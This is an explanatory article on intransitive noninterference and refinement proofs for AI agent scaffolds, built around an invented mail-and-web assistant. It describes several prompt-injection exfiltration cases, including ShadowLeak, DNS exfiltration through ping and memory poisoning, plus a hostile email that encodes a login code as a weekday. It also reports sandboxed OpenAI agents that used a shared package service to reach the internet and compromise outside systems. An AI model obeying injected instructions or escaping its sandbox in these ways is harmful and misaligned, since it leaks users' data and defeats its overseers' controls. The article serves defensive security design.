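# Intransitive noninterference and refinement proofs for tool-using AI agents

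## Agents, tools and the question of where data may go

Intransitive noninterference is a formal security policy for computer systems that lets information pass from a private source to a public channel only through named intermediaries, such as a component that reviews each message before release. Computer scientists developed it in the 1980s and early 1990s with military systems and encryption devices in mind. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) uses the standard example, a device that encrypts network traffic. Readable messages enter on one side. Their bodies cross to the network side through an encryption unit, and their address headers, which network switches must read, cross through a bypass. The policy is called "intransitive" because the readable side may send to the encryption unit, and the encryption unit may send to the network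 side, but the readable side may not send to the network side directly.

AI agents raise the same problem. An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps by calling tools and reading their results, and people now connect agents to both their private mail and the open web. An intransitive policy can state, precisely enough for a mathematical proof, that nothing from the mail reaches the web except through a check. The traditional way to show that the software around the model follows such a policy is a refinement proof, which establishes that a detailed system does nothing its simpler design rules out.

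### How a scaffold runs a model

A language model only turns text into more text. The ordinary software around it, called the scaffold (or, in some papers, the harness), does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command that lists files. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

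The model never operates a tool itself. It emits a request in a fixed format, and the application controls whether the request is carried out, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The scaffold can therefore refuse a request before it runs. The prompt is harder to control. In Codex, each new prompt normally contains the whole of the previous one, so an email that a tool fetched early on is still in the prompt many steps later, and any later request may depend on it. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items. This list includes an encrypted item that carries over the model's understanding of the conversation, so private text may survive in a form that the scaffold cannot inspect.

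Many scaffolds also keep a memory, a store that outlasts the conversation and feeds later prompts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security groups, describes an attack on the memory feature of ChatGPT's Mac app. A malicious document or website planted instructions in the memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the user's data.

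A scaffold can also start sub-agents, which are further model runs with their own prompts. A sub-agent's answer returns to the first model much as a tool result would. The closest equivalent in Costa and colleagues' design is a second model with no tools. The scaffold can force this model's answers into a fixed format, such as yes or no, which limits how much a malicious text can influence the first model through them.

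### One email, two permitted tools

In a prompt injection attack, an agent follows instructions in text that its user only wanted it to read. *ShadowLeak* (2025), by the security company Radware, reports that an attacker could make ChatGPT leak a user's mail if the user had connected it to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web. The attacker sent the user an email with instructions hidden in white-on-white text or tiny type. When the user later asked the Deep Research feature for a report that drew on the inbox, the agent read the email and followed the instructions. According to The Decoder, the agent took personal data from a different email, encoded it, and put it in a web address that belonged to the attacker. Requesting that address sent the data to the attacker. The user didn't have to click anything, and the request came from OpenAI's own servers. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June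 2025 and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

The agent used two tools, one to read mail and one to open web pages, and it had permission for both. Opening a page also sends the requested address to the site, and sites commonly log these addresses, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. A list of permitted tools doesn't restrict what the address contains, so it doesn't stop the agent from including a line from the inbox.

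Stricter lists provide limited protection. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran the network-testing command `ping` without approval. In another case from *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a prompt hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and send them out by putting them in the server name that `ping` looked up.

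Denning (1976) drew this distinction fifty years earlier in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. She wrote that most access controls govern immediate access to an object but don't account for the paths information can follow afterwards. Methods that follow those paths are called information-flow control. OpenAI has since deployed a mechanism with a similar aim, called Safe Url. According to OpenAI, it tries to detect when a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

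### The mail assistant

A small invented system will serve as the example from here on. A user asks an assistant to book a restaurant table for the day that a colleague proposed by email. The assistant has three domains, a domain being any part of a system that counts as one sender and receiver of information. MAIL reads the private mail and finds the day. WEB sends requests to outside sites. CHECK stands between them as the release point, the trusted domain through which private data must pass to become public. It lets through a day of the week and holds back anything else. The policy is the list of pairs between which information may flow directly:

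| From | to MAIL | to CHECK | to WEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL | – | yes | **no** |
| CHECK | yes | – | yes |
| WEB | yes | yes | – |

The policy forbids only one direct flow, from MAIL to WEB. WEB may send to MAIL, so a hostile web page can still inject instructions into the model that reads the mail, as can a hostile email. The policy allows this but requires that a MAIL domain under an attacker's control can reach the outside only through CHECK. MAIL and WEB therefore cannot share one prompt. If a single model both reads the inbox and writes the web requests, the two are one domain and the policy cannot separate them.

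### Labels and how they combine

The usual way to track data is to attach a label to each piece, recording how secret or how trustworthy its sources are. Confidentiality concerns who may learn the data, and integrity concerns who may have influenced it. An email from a stranger is typically both confidential and low in integrity, because its contents are private to the people on it and anybody could have written them.

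Labels are ordered from less to more restrictive. In the simplest scheme, public lies below secret, and trusted lies below untrusted. Data derived from two sources takes the least upper bound of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Anything computed from a public and a secret text is therefore secret, and one untrusted source makes the result untrusted. A set of labels in which such bounds always exist is a lattice, subject to some technical conditions. Costa and colleagues also use a finer version in which a confidentiality label is the set of people allowed to read the data. When two texts are combined, the result is labeled with the intersection of their sets. An integrity label can be the set of people who may have written the data, in which case the result takes the union.

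Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has sent a curious question. Once the agent has read both emails, whatever it writes carries the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it may not reply to Marco on its own authority.

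The rule is cautious because nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of a prompt a model's answer came from, so the safe assumption is that it came from all of them. One private email can then make every later response private. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that an agent's label "can quickly become too restrictive". Some recent agent systems track labels this way and work around the problem.

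A more basic obstacle for the mail assistant is that an ordering of labels cannot express the rule that MAIL's data may reach WEB only through CHECK. Denning argued that permitted flows must be transitive. If a program may copy *a* into *b* and *b* into *c*, it can already move *a* into *c* in two steps, so forbidding the direct copy would be inconsistent. Rushby proved that the policies an ordering of labels can define are exactly the transitive ones. In the table above, MAIL may send to CHECK, so CHECK's label must be at least as high as MAIL's. CHECK may send to WEB, so WEB's label must be at least as high as CHECK's. WEB's label is then at least as high as MAIL's, so MAIL may send to WEB directly, which is the one thing the policy forbids. Systems built on labels get around this with declassification, an authorised exception that lowers a label.

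### The purge definition

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, took another approach and defined security by what an observer can see. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. They made this exact with a simple abstract machine. In the version that van der Meyden (2012), in *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference*, uses, the machine consists of:

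- a set of states, one of which is the start state;
- a set of actions, each of which belongs to one domain;
- a function *step*, which gives the next state for any state and action;
- a function *obs*, which gives what a domain observes in a given state.

Let α be any finite sequence of actions, and let run(α) be the state that the machine reaches by performing α from the start. For a domain *u*, let purge(α, *u*) be what remains of α after deleting every action whose domain may not send to *u*. The machine is secure if, for every α and every *u*,

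obs(*u*, run(α)) = obs(*u*, run(purge(α, *u*))).

In other words, each domain observes exactly what it would have observed if the forbidden domains had done nothing. The condition covers every possible sequence of actions, including those a model would choose under an attacker's influence, so it doesn't assume that the model behaves well. It does assume that *obs* includes everything an observer can perceive, and that *step* is deterministic, which fits a language model poorly.

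The mail assistant can be put into this form with a state that has two slots, *draft* and *outgoing*, both empty at the start. MAIL has the actions *thursday* and *friday*, each of which stands for finding that day in an email and writing it into *draft*. CHECK has an action *release*, which copies *draft* into *outgoing* if *draft* holds only a day of the week. WEB observes *outgoing*.

At the end of the run *thursday, release*, WEB observes "Thursday". The purge for WEB keeps *release* but deletes *thursday*, because MAIL may not send to WEB. When *release* runs alone, the draft is empty, so WEB observes nothing. The two observations differ, so the machine is insecure under the definition, even though CHECK did exactly what its designers wanted.

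Improving CHECK would not help, because the run *friday, release* purges to the same single action. WEB's observation would have to be the same whether the colleague wrote Thursday, Friday or nothing, so a release point that meets this standard never releases anything that depends on the mail. Adding the missing pair, so that MAIL may send to WEB, would not help either. Every pair would then be permitted, the purge would delete nothing, and the two sides of the equation would be identical. Even a machine in which MAIL pastes the whole inbox into *outgoing* would pass. The purge definition can therefore only reject both the careful assistant and the leaky one, or accept both.

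Goguen and Meseguer intended their framework to cover intransitive flows, but Rushby writes that their method for this was incorrect and that they recognised this in a second paper. The only sensible reading he found of such policies under the original definition splits the middle domain into two isolated halves, one that receives from MAIL and one that sends to WEB, so nothing from MAIL can reach WEB through it. Costa and colleagues similarly conclude that, for agents, full noninterference would in effect ban any tool call that may write public data after a call that may have read secret data. They settle for a weaker guarantee, which covers the data that tools move but not what an observer could infer from the choice of tools. In 1987, Haigh and Young had instead kept noninterference and changed the purge, so that a MAIL action stays in the run if a suitable CHECK action follows it.

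### From the design to the running scaffold

Suppose the mail assistant satisfies a better definition. That result covers only its specification, a machine with two slots and three named actions that describes what the system may do but not how. The implementation is the code that runs, with its prompt builder, message queues, error handling and logs. A refinement proof connects the two by showing that the specification allows every behaviour of the implementation. Goguen and Meseguer already asked for a proof that the high-level design satisfies the policy, then a proof that the code satisfies the design, perhaps through a series of increasingly detailed machines.

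The second step is easy to neglect, and a recent incident shows what can happen when it is. OpenAI ran agents in separate sandboxes with restricted network access, for internal training and evaluation and with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The sandboxes shared a service for fetching software packages, which would have looked like routine infrastructure on a diagram of permitted flows. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents used that service to communicate across runs and to reach the internet. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, with no outside attacker directing them.

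A scaffold for the mail assistant would include details that the three-domain design omits, such as a log that two domains both write to or an error message that passes from one to the other. Even if the design obeys the policy, the running scaffold might not.

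## Policies under which permitted flows do not chain

A useful definition has to accept a day that CHECK releases but reject one that MAIL passes to WEB without going through CHECK. Rushby's encryption controller also needs a rule about the route information takes. Red, the side that handles readable data, may affect Black, the network side, only through Crypto or Bypass.

Haigh and Young's changed purge allows an action by Red to affect Black only if Crypto or Bypass acts at some point afterwards, so classifying Red's action requires looking at the rest of the run.

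### The intransitive purge

Rushby made this exact with a function called *sources*. For a run α and an observer *u*, sources(α, *u*) is the set of domains from which a permitted chain of effects can reach *u* during α. The calculation works backwards from the end of the run:

- For the empty run, the set is {*u*}.
- For a run that starts with action *a* and continues with α, take sources(α, *u*). Add the domain of *a* if the policy lets it send to some domain already in that set.

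Every domain may send to itself. The intransitive purge, ipurge(α, *u*), keeps an action if its domain is in the set at the moment the backward calculation has dealt with that action, and deletes it otherwise. A machine is IP-secure if, for every α and every *u*,

obs(*u*, run(α)) = obs(*u*, run(ipurge(α, *u*))).

This is Goguen and Meseguer's equation with a different purge in it.

To apply it to the mail assistant, we give WEB an action *book*, which sends the content of *outgoing* to the restaurant's site and leaves both slots unchanged. The table shows two runs as seen by WEB, each worked backward from its last action.

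| Run | Action | Domain | May send to a domain in the set? | Set afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *thursday, release, book* | *book* | WEB | yes, to itself | {WEB} | keep |
| | *release* | CHECK | yes, to WEB | {CHECK, WEB} | keep |
| | *thursday* | MAIL | yes, to CHECK | {MAIL, CHECK, WEB} | keep |
| *release, thursday, book* | *book* | WEB | yes, to itself | {WEB} | keep |
| | *thursday* | MAIL | no | {WEB} | **delete** |
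| | *release* | CHECK | yes, to WEB | {CHECK, WEB} | keep |

The purge deletes nothing from the run *thursday, release, book*, so both sides of the equation are the same run. WEB may therefore observe "Thursday", a release that the original definition rejected.

In the run *release, thursday, book*, CHECK acts before there is anything to release, so the purge removes *thursday* and leaves *release, book*. IP-security requires WEB to observe the same thing in both runs. The mail assistant passes, because *draft* is empty when *release* runs and *outgoing* stays empty either way. If a faulty MAIL also wrote the day into *outgoing*, WEB would observe "Thursday" in the full run and nothing in the purged one, and the machine would fail.

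The purge for WEB also deletes a change the colleague makes after the release. In *thursday, release, friday*, it keeps the first two actions and deletes *friday*, so nothing WEB observes may depend on the colleague's new choice of day until CHECK acts again.

Rushby proved that when a policy's permitted flows chain, the intransitive purge deletes exactly the same actions as the ordinary one. He therefore proposed treating the intransitive definition as the general theory and called it a historical accident that the transitive case came first.

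The purge depends on whether CHECK acted after MAIL, but not on what CHECK did. Any later CHECK action, even one that only tidies a log, makes every earlier MAIL action permissible. A machine whose *release* copies the entire inbox would therefore also be IP-secure, so any limit on what CHECK may reveal must be specified separately.

### Conditions on single steps

IP-security is a statement about infinitely many runs, so nobody can establish it by trying them all. The unwinding conditions replace it with checks on single steps. For each domain *u*, the person doing the proof chooses an equivalence relation on states, written s ~*u* t and read as "s and t look alike to *u*". The relations have to satisfy three conditions for all states s and t, every domain *u* and every action *a*:

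- **Output consistency.** If s ~*u* t, then obs(*u*, s) = obs(*u*, t).
- **Local respect.** If the domain of *a* may not send to *u*, then s ~*u* step(s, *a*).
- **Weak step consistency.** If s ~*u* t, and s and t also look alike to the domain of *a*, then step(s, *a*) ~*u* step(t, *a*).

Weak step consistency means that what *u* sees after an action may depend only on what *u* and the acting domain saw before it. The older, transitive theory used a stronger condition, under which it may depend only on what *u* saw before. The mail assistant violates the stronger condition. Two states in which *outgoing* is empty, one with an empty draft and one with "Thursday" in the draft, look alike to WEB before *release* but not after it. Weak step consistency allows this difference because CHECK performs *release* and can tell the two states apart.

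In the proof for the mail assistant, two states look alike to WEB if they have the same *outgoing*, and to CHECK if they have the same *draft*. MAIL observes neither slot, so all states look alike to it. Output consistency is immediate. The only forbidden pair is MAIL to WEB, so local respect requires only that *thursday* and *friday* do not change *outgoing*. For weak step consistency, the only nontrivial case is the effect of *release* on WEB. If two states agree on both slots, they agree on *outgoing* after *release*, whether or not CHECK let the draft through.

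Rushby's theorem is that the three conditions imply IP-security. The proof compares a full run from state s with the purged run from state t, and shows that the two current states always look alike to every domain in the *sources* set for the remaining actions. To maintain this, the proof must show that the states still look alike to any domain *v* that remains in the set after the next action *a*.

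- If the purge keeps *a*, both sides perform it. Either the domain of *a* may send to *v*, or it may not. If it may, then that domain is itself in the set, so the states looked alike both to it and to *v*, and weak step consistency says that they still look alike to *v*. If it may not, local respect says that neither side has changed as far as *v* can see.
- If the purge deletes *a*, only the full run performs it. The domain of *a* may not send to any domain that remains in the set, or the purge would have kept the action. By local respect, none of those domains can see a difference.

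At the end of the run the set has shrunk to {*u*}, so the final states look alike to *u*. If both sides start from the machine's start state, output consistency then gives the equation for IP-security.

Earlier attempts had gone wrong, so Rushby also had a verification system check the proof. Haigh and Young's theorem had kept the strong form of step consistency and changed local respect instead. Rushby used a system of four domains to argue that this could not work. Two domains each set a register, a third writes the sum of the registers to another location, and the fourth reads only that location. The system is secure if the third domain is the permitted intermediary. Under strong step consistency, however, the change in the sum has to follow from what the reader already sees, so the reader's view must include both registers. The conditions then can't distinguish this system from a broken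 version in which the reader adds the registers itself.

### Read and write restrictions

Inventing suitable relations takes some skill, but there is a kind of system for which they come ready-made. Suppose that the state consists of named storage locations, and that each domain has a list of locations it may read and a list it may write. Rushby required three things of the machine. What a domain observes depends only on locations it may read. When an action changes a location, the new value depends only on locations the acting domain may read. And an action changes only locations that its domain may write. If the machine works this way, a single condition on the lists is enough for security:

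if some location is on *u*'s write list and on *v*'s read list, the policy must let *u* send to *v*.

The relations are the obvious ones: two states look alike to a domain if all the locations it may read have the same values.

| Domain | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| MAIL | – | *draft* |
| CHECK | *draft* | *outgoing* |
| WEB | *outgoing* | – |

MAIL writes to locations that CHECK reads, and CHECK writes to locations that WEB reads. The policy permits both flows, but no location is on both MAIL's write list and WEB's read list. The corresponding theorem for transitive policies also requires a domain to be able to read everything that its permitted senders can read. In the mail assistant, that condition would give WEB access to the draft, so it must be dropped, and weak step consistency makes it unnecessary.

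Van der Meyden relaxed one of Rushby's three requirements so that a location's new value may also depend on its old value, even if the acting domain can't read the location. A domain can then add a line to a log or increase a counter without permission to read either, as scaffolds often do.

He also worked out a larger example, in which a release point receives messages from a private side and a public side. It has a separate input buffer for each, so that senders can get acknowledgements without opening a covert channel from the private side to the public one. The mail assistant needs the same precaution, because MAIL and WEB may both send to CHECK, and a programmer might well give CHECK a single queue. If WEB gets an error whenever that queue is full, then WEB in effect reads a location that MAIL writes, and MAIL can signal to WEB by filling the queue. To confirm that real code keeps to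 the lists, van der Meyden suggests static analysis, which checks the locations each action reads and writes without running the program.

### Two private sources and the order in which they acted

In *What, indeed, is intransitive noninterference?*, first published in 2007, van der Meyden argued that IP-security permits flows that the policy was meant to rule out. His example has two private sources, H1 and H2, a release point for each, D1 and D2, and a public observer, L. The policy permits only the flows H1 to D1, H2 to D2, D1 to L and D2 to L. Each domain has one action, written as the domain's name in lower case.

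In the runs *h1, h2, d1, d2* and *h2, h1, d1, d2*, each source acts before its release point does, so the intransitive purge for L keeps all four actions in their original order. The purged runs therefore differ, and IP-security allows L's observations to differ too. For example, a machine that shows L a 1 if *h1* came first and a 2 if *h2* came first can be IP-secure.

L could not have obtained this fact from its permitted senders. *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (van der Meyden, 2008) shows this by listing everything each release point sees. In both runs, D1 first sees nothing, then sees that H1 has acted, and then performs *d1*. It has no clock, so it can't tell whether the first stage was long or short. The same is true of D2. Even if the two release points pooled everything they had seen, they could not work out which source acted first. IP-security therefore violates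 van der Meyden's principle that a domain should know only those facts about others that its permitted senders could have worked out together.

The flaw comes from keeping the surviving actions in one sequence, which records their order whether or not anybody was entitled to know it. TA-security replaces the sequence with a record of what each domain was permitted to know. The name refers to the transmission of information about actions. The function ta(α, *u*) builds up the record one action at a time, this time from the beginning of the run:

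- ta(ε, *u*) = ε, where ε is the empty run and stands here for knowing nothing.
- If the domain of *a* may not send to *u*, then ta(α*a*, *u*) = ta(α, *u*).
- Otherwise ta(α*a*, *u*) = (ta(α, *u*), ta(α, *d*), *a*), where *d* is the domain of *a*.

The three parts of the bracket are the information *u* was already permitted to have, the information the acting domain was permitted to have when it acted, and the action itself. A machine is TA-secure if *u* observes the same thing at the end of any two runs α and β for which ta(α, *u*) = ta(β, *u*).

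For the run *h1, h2, d1, d2*, the state of knowledge after the two private actions is

ta(*h1 h2*, D1) = (ε, ε, *h1*)
ta(*h1 h2*, D2) = (ε, ε, *h2*)
ta(*h1 h2*, L) = ε.

The action *h2* adds nothing to D1's record, because H2 may not send to D1, and *h1* adds nothing to D2's. Then the release points act, and each passes on its own record:

ta(*h1 h2 d1*, L) = (ε, (ε, ε, *h1*), *d1*)
ta(*h1 h2 d1 d2*, L) = ((ε, (ε, ε, *h1*), *d1*), (ε, ε, *h2*), *d2*).

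If the run starts with *h2, h1* instead, the records of D1, D2 and L after two actions are the same as before, so L's final record is the same. TA-security requires L to observe the same thing in both runs, so the machine that shows a 1 or a 2 fails. L may still learn that *d1* came before *d2*, since both release points send to it directly.

A scaffold can easily have this leak. Suppose one sub-agent reads the user's mail and another reads medical files, each makes one request per task, and each has its own release check. The scaffold numbers the requests from a shared counter so that engineers can trace them later, but the checks don't receive the numbers. Once both checks have released their messages, the scaffold sends the messages to an outside service with the two request numbers in the header. The service can now tell whether the agent consulted the medical files before or after the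 mail. Neither check released that information or had access to it. The scaffold satisfies IP-security but not TA-security.

Small changes would make the leak worse, and it would then violate IP-security too. If the scaffold sent the number 2 with the first released message, the service would learn of another private request before anyone had released it. If the checks could read the numbers, information about activity in the medical files would reach the mail check, which the policy also forbids. The simplest repair is to number the messages when the checks release them, because the outside service is allowed to know the release order.

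The existing proof methods didn't share the flaw. Van der Meyden showed that a machine that satisfies Rushby's unwinding conditions is TA-secure, not just IP-secure. In the example, H2 may not send to H1 or D1, so by local respect the start state and the state after *h2* look alike to both. By weak step consistency, they still look alike to D1 after *h1*. It follows that the two orders of *h1* and *h2* look alike to D1, and by the same argument to D2. They also look alike to L, because neither source may send to L. Applying weak step consistency to *d1* and then *d2* shows that the final states look alike to L. A machine that obeys the read and write restrictions is also TA-secure, since it satisfies the same conditions.

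A machine is TA-secure exactly when suitable unwinding relations exist for an "unfolded" copy of it, in which every state records the entire history of actions. Such relations may not exist on the original machine even if it is secure, so an engineer who fails to find an unwinding there hasn't shown that there is a leak.

### What the release point has actually seen

TA-security lets CHECK pass on any information it was permitted to have, even if it never observed that information. Van der Meyden gives the example of a release point that forwards an email attachment without opening it. TA-security counts this as secure, which is awkward if the release point is meant to inspect what leaves.

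He defined two stricter notions for such cases. Under TO-security, where the O stands for observations, an action can transmit only what the acting domain had already observed when it acted. ITO-security, where the I stands for immediate, also allows it to transmit what the domain observes as a result of that same action. In terms of the mail assistant, there are three ways to build CHECK:

- CHECK is shown the draft before it performs *release*. This satisfies TO-security, and the weaker definitions too.
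- CHECK first sees the draft at the moment *release* sends it to WEB. This satisfies ITO-security but not TO-security.
- CHECK performs *release* and never sees what it sent. This satisfies TA-security but not ITO-security.

For an agent, TO roughly corresponds to a reviewer who can stop a message, and ITO to one who sees the message only as it leaves and so can report it but not stop it. *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2007) makes a related distinction between a policy under which a release point can audit flows and one under which it controls them.

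The five notions, including the original purge definition (called P-security), can be ordered by strength. P-security implies TO-security, which implies ITO-security, which implies TA-security, which implies IP-security, and none of these implications can be reversed. In *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference*, Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues (2018) determined how hard it is to decide automatically whether a finite-state system satisfies each one.

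| Definition | What an action by CHECK may convey to WEB | Automatic decision |
|---|---|---|
| P | only that CHECK performed it | polynomial time |
| TO | also what CHECK had observed before acting | impossible in general |
| ITO | also what CHECK observes as a result of acting | impossible in general |
| TA | also whatever else CHECK was permitted to know | polynomial time |
| IP | also the order of private actions that no release point could know | polynomial time |

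"Impossible in general" means no algorithm gives the right answer for every finite system. "Polynomial time" means the running time grows at most as a fixed power of the system's size. For IP-security, the best earlier method had a doubly exponential bound, which makes it impractical for all but the smallest systems. Eggert and colleagues' algorithms also return a simple counterexample when a system is insecure. These algorithms are practical for a design with a few slots and actions, like the mail assistant, but much less so for a complete scaffold, whose possible states include every prompt it might hold.

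### Roscoe and Goldsmith's objection

Roscoe and Goldsmith made a different criticism of IP-security in 1999, after trying and failing to use it to reason about release points. They started again in CSP, a mathematical notation for communicating processes. They let all the domains that may not send to *u* behave in any way, and required that what *u* and its permitted senders have done still fully determines what can happen next at *u*.

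When van der Meyden translated his machines into CSP, Roscoe and Goldsmith's definition matched either P-security or ITO-security, depending on how the translation treats observations. Their treatment of release points used the version that matches P-security. P-security would normally forbid every release, and they avoid this only by assuming that an action's name contains the data it releases. In the mail assistant, the single action *release* would become seven actions, one for each day of the week, and *release-thursday* would write "Thursday" into *outgoing* whatever the draft contained. WEB's observations would then depend only on CHECK's actions, so the assistant would be P-secure.

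This can be a sensible design when there are only seven possible messages, but somebody still has to read the draft and choose *release-thursday*. The definition treats that choice as an input from outside the machine. If a language model makes the choice after reading the mail, information from the mail travels through the choice of action, and the proof doesn't cover that flow.

### Nontransitive noninterference

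A policy with the same three kinds of entry (A may send to B, B may send to C, A may not send to C) can also mean that nothing that depends on A's data may reach C by any route, including through B. B can still send C data of its own. Lu and Zhang introduced this much stricter reading, *nontransitive* noninterference, in 2020 for programs built from components that don't trust each other. For example, a user of a social network might want friends to see a photo, but not friends of friends.

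Ahmadpanah, Askarov and Sabelfeld, in *Nontransitive Policies Transpiled*, warn against confusing nontransitive with intransitive noninterference, and show that the nontransitive kind needs no new theory. They give every variable two labels, one for the data it starts with and one for the data it may end up with. Suppose that Alice may send to Bob and Bob to Charlie, but Alice may not send to Charlie. Alice's data starts with the label {Alice}, and Charlie's variables may end up with data from {Bob, Charlie}. If a program copies Alice's data to Bob and then to Charlie, data labelled {Alice} reaches a variable that allows only subsets of {Bob, Charlie}, and an ordinary information-flow checker reports the error. They did this for Java programs with an existing tool, JOANA. When labels are sets of components, the number of possible labels grows exponentially with the number of components, but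 they also found an encoding in which it grows only quadratically.

If a developer enforced the mail assistant's policy table in this way, the user could never book a restaurant table for the day given in the email. But nontransitive noninterference is the right choice for data that has no legitimate reason to leave. A user may want a sub-agent to consult medical files when answering questions, but want nothing derived from those files to influence a web request, even after a careful release check. One agent may need both kinds of rule, and a table of permitted pairs doesn't show which kind its author intended.

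### Choosing a definition for an agent

For an agent that must release some private data, TA-security is the best default. It permits release through CHECK, rules out the leak of ordering information, and follows from the unwinding conditions and the read and write restrictions that engineers would use anyway. IP-security would save little proof effort and would allow leaks through shared infrastructure, which scaffolds have a lot of.

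The drawback of TA-security is that designers have to split or hide shared counters, queues and identifiers that would otherwise be convenient. In the medical example, they could avoid this by adding a pair to the policy, so that the mail sub-agent may also send to the medical check. The policy would then allow the check to receive and pass on the order of the two requests, but also everything else in the mail, which is far more than a shared request number requires.

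If the release check is supposed to read what it approves, TO-security describes the requirement better. No general algorithm can test whether a system is TO-secure, but a developer can design a system to satisfy the property. Van der Meyden proved that a system with suitable read and write restrictions is TO-secure if every domain observes the full content of every location it may read. The mail assistant meets this condition as long as CHECK always observes the whole draft.

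TO-security is also more fragile, because hiding information from a domain can break it. The same is true of ITO-security, whereas hiding information preserves P-, TA- and IP-security. Van der Meyden showed this with a release point that is secure until a designer hides from it the data it releases. An engineer who shortens the text shown to CHECK to save tokens could break the property too. And "observed" only means that CHECK was given the text. If CHECK is a language model, it may have the whole draft in its prompt and still miss what matters.

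All these definitions assume a fixed policy and a deterministic machine, but an agent's policy often changes during a task, for instance when a user approves a new tool. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) extends TA-security to policies that change during a run, and finds several reasonable ways to do so. Earlier definitions for changing policies were built on the intransitive purge, and they also accept the system that reveals which source acted first. For nondeterministic machines, Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang propose several generalisations of TA-security in *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems*.

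## What passes through the release point

The mail assistant's policy fixes the route private data takes to the web, but it doesn't limit what or how much CHECK releases. If CHECK copied the whole inbox into *outgoing*, the assistant would still be TA-secure, because every email would have gone from MAIL to CHECK to WEB.

The policy treats all of CHECK's actions alike, which is part of the problem. In *Unwinding Conditional Noninterference* (2010), Chenyi Zhang suggests letting only some of the middle domain's actions carry information onward. In the mail assistant, these would include *release* but not an action that tidies a log. An auditor would then know which actions to examine, but *release* could still send anything.

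### Forwarding without reading

A release point may not even know what it is sending, as in van der Meyden's example of the unopened attachment. Suppose CHECK never sees the draft, and compare a run in which MAIL finds Thursday with one in which it finds Friday. The TA records for WEB are

ta(*thursday release*, WEB) = (ε, (ε, ε, *thursday*), *release*)
ta(*friday release*, WEB) = (ε, (ε, ε, *friday*), *release*).

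The records differ, so under TA-security WEB may observe a different day in each run. The middle entry is what the policy allowed CHECK to know. TO-security replaces it with CHECK's view, a list of everything CHECK actually did and observed. A CHECK that never sees the draft observes the same blank, written ⊥, in both runs:

to(*thursday release*, WEB) = to(*friday release*, WEB) = (*o*, ⊥, *release*),

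where *o* is what WEB observed at the start. The two records are equal, so WEB would have to observe the same thing in both runs. It doesn't, and the assistant fails. TO-security therefore sets a lower limit on the sender's knowledge as well as an upper limit on the recipient's.

Some agents deliberately forward data unread. FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues, can keep a tool result in a hidden variable. The planner passes the variable to another tool without reading its contents, so hostile instructions inside it can't reach the planner. But if the planner is also the release point, it can't check what it releases, and another component has to inspect the contents before they leave.

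*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) has a related rule for data that an agent copies without interpreting. An agent may copy an email body into a designated field, but the copy keeps a record of its source. If another agent that can take actions later reads the copy, the scaffold again treats it as text that an outsider may have written.

Reading the data doesn't limit the amount either. A CHECK that observes the entire inbox and then sends it is TO-secure.

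### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, classify rules for releasing private data by what leaves, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. The mail assistant could have a rule of each kind:

| Dimension | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| What | Only the day that the colleague proposed may leave. |
| Who | A stranger's email may not determine which private facts leave. |
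| Where | Private data may leave only through CHECK. |
| When | Nothing may leave until the user has asked for a booking. |

Intransitive noninterference is a "where" rule because it governs the path information takes between domains. Sabelfeld and Sands use the same category for rules about which lines of code may release data.

A system can follow one kind of release rule and still be unsafe in a way the rule doesn't cover. In one example, a shop is allowed to log up to four digits of a credit card number at each purchase. The rule limits what is logged but not who chooses the digits, so an attacker who can request different digits each time can get all sixteen in four purchases.

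Sorting the possible secrets into groups makes a "what" rule exact. An observer may learn which group the secret is in and nothing more, so any two secrets in the same group must produce the same public output. If a program may reveal only whether a number is even or odd, there are two groups. For the mail assistant, two inboxes would be in the same group if the colleague's message proposes the same day in both.

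CHECK tests only whether the draft is a day of the week, so it doesn't enforce this rule. "Monday" passes whether the colleague proposed it or MAIL chose it to encode something else.

### When an attacker chooses what leaves

Suppose a hostile email tells MAIL to find the latest six-digit login code in the inbox and write Monday if the code starts with 0, Tuesday if it starts with 1, and so on, with Sunday for 6 or above. CHECK releases the day because it is valid. Anyone who can read the booking request can then learn something about the code's first digit.

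Robust declassification requires that an active attacker, who can interfere with the system, learn no more than a passive attacker, who only watches. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, illustrate it with the one-line program *p* := *u* × *s*, where *s* is secret, *p* is public, and *u* starts at zero. A passive attacker sees only a zero, but an active attacker can set *u* to 1 and read the secret. The mail assistant fails in the same way, because a passive observer learns the day of the dinner, while the sender of the hostile email learns part of a login code.

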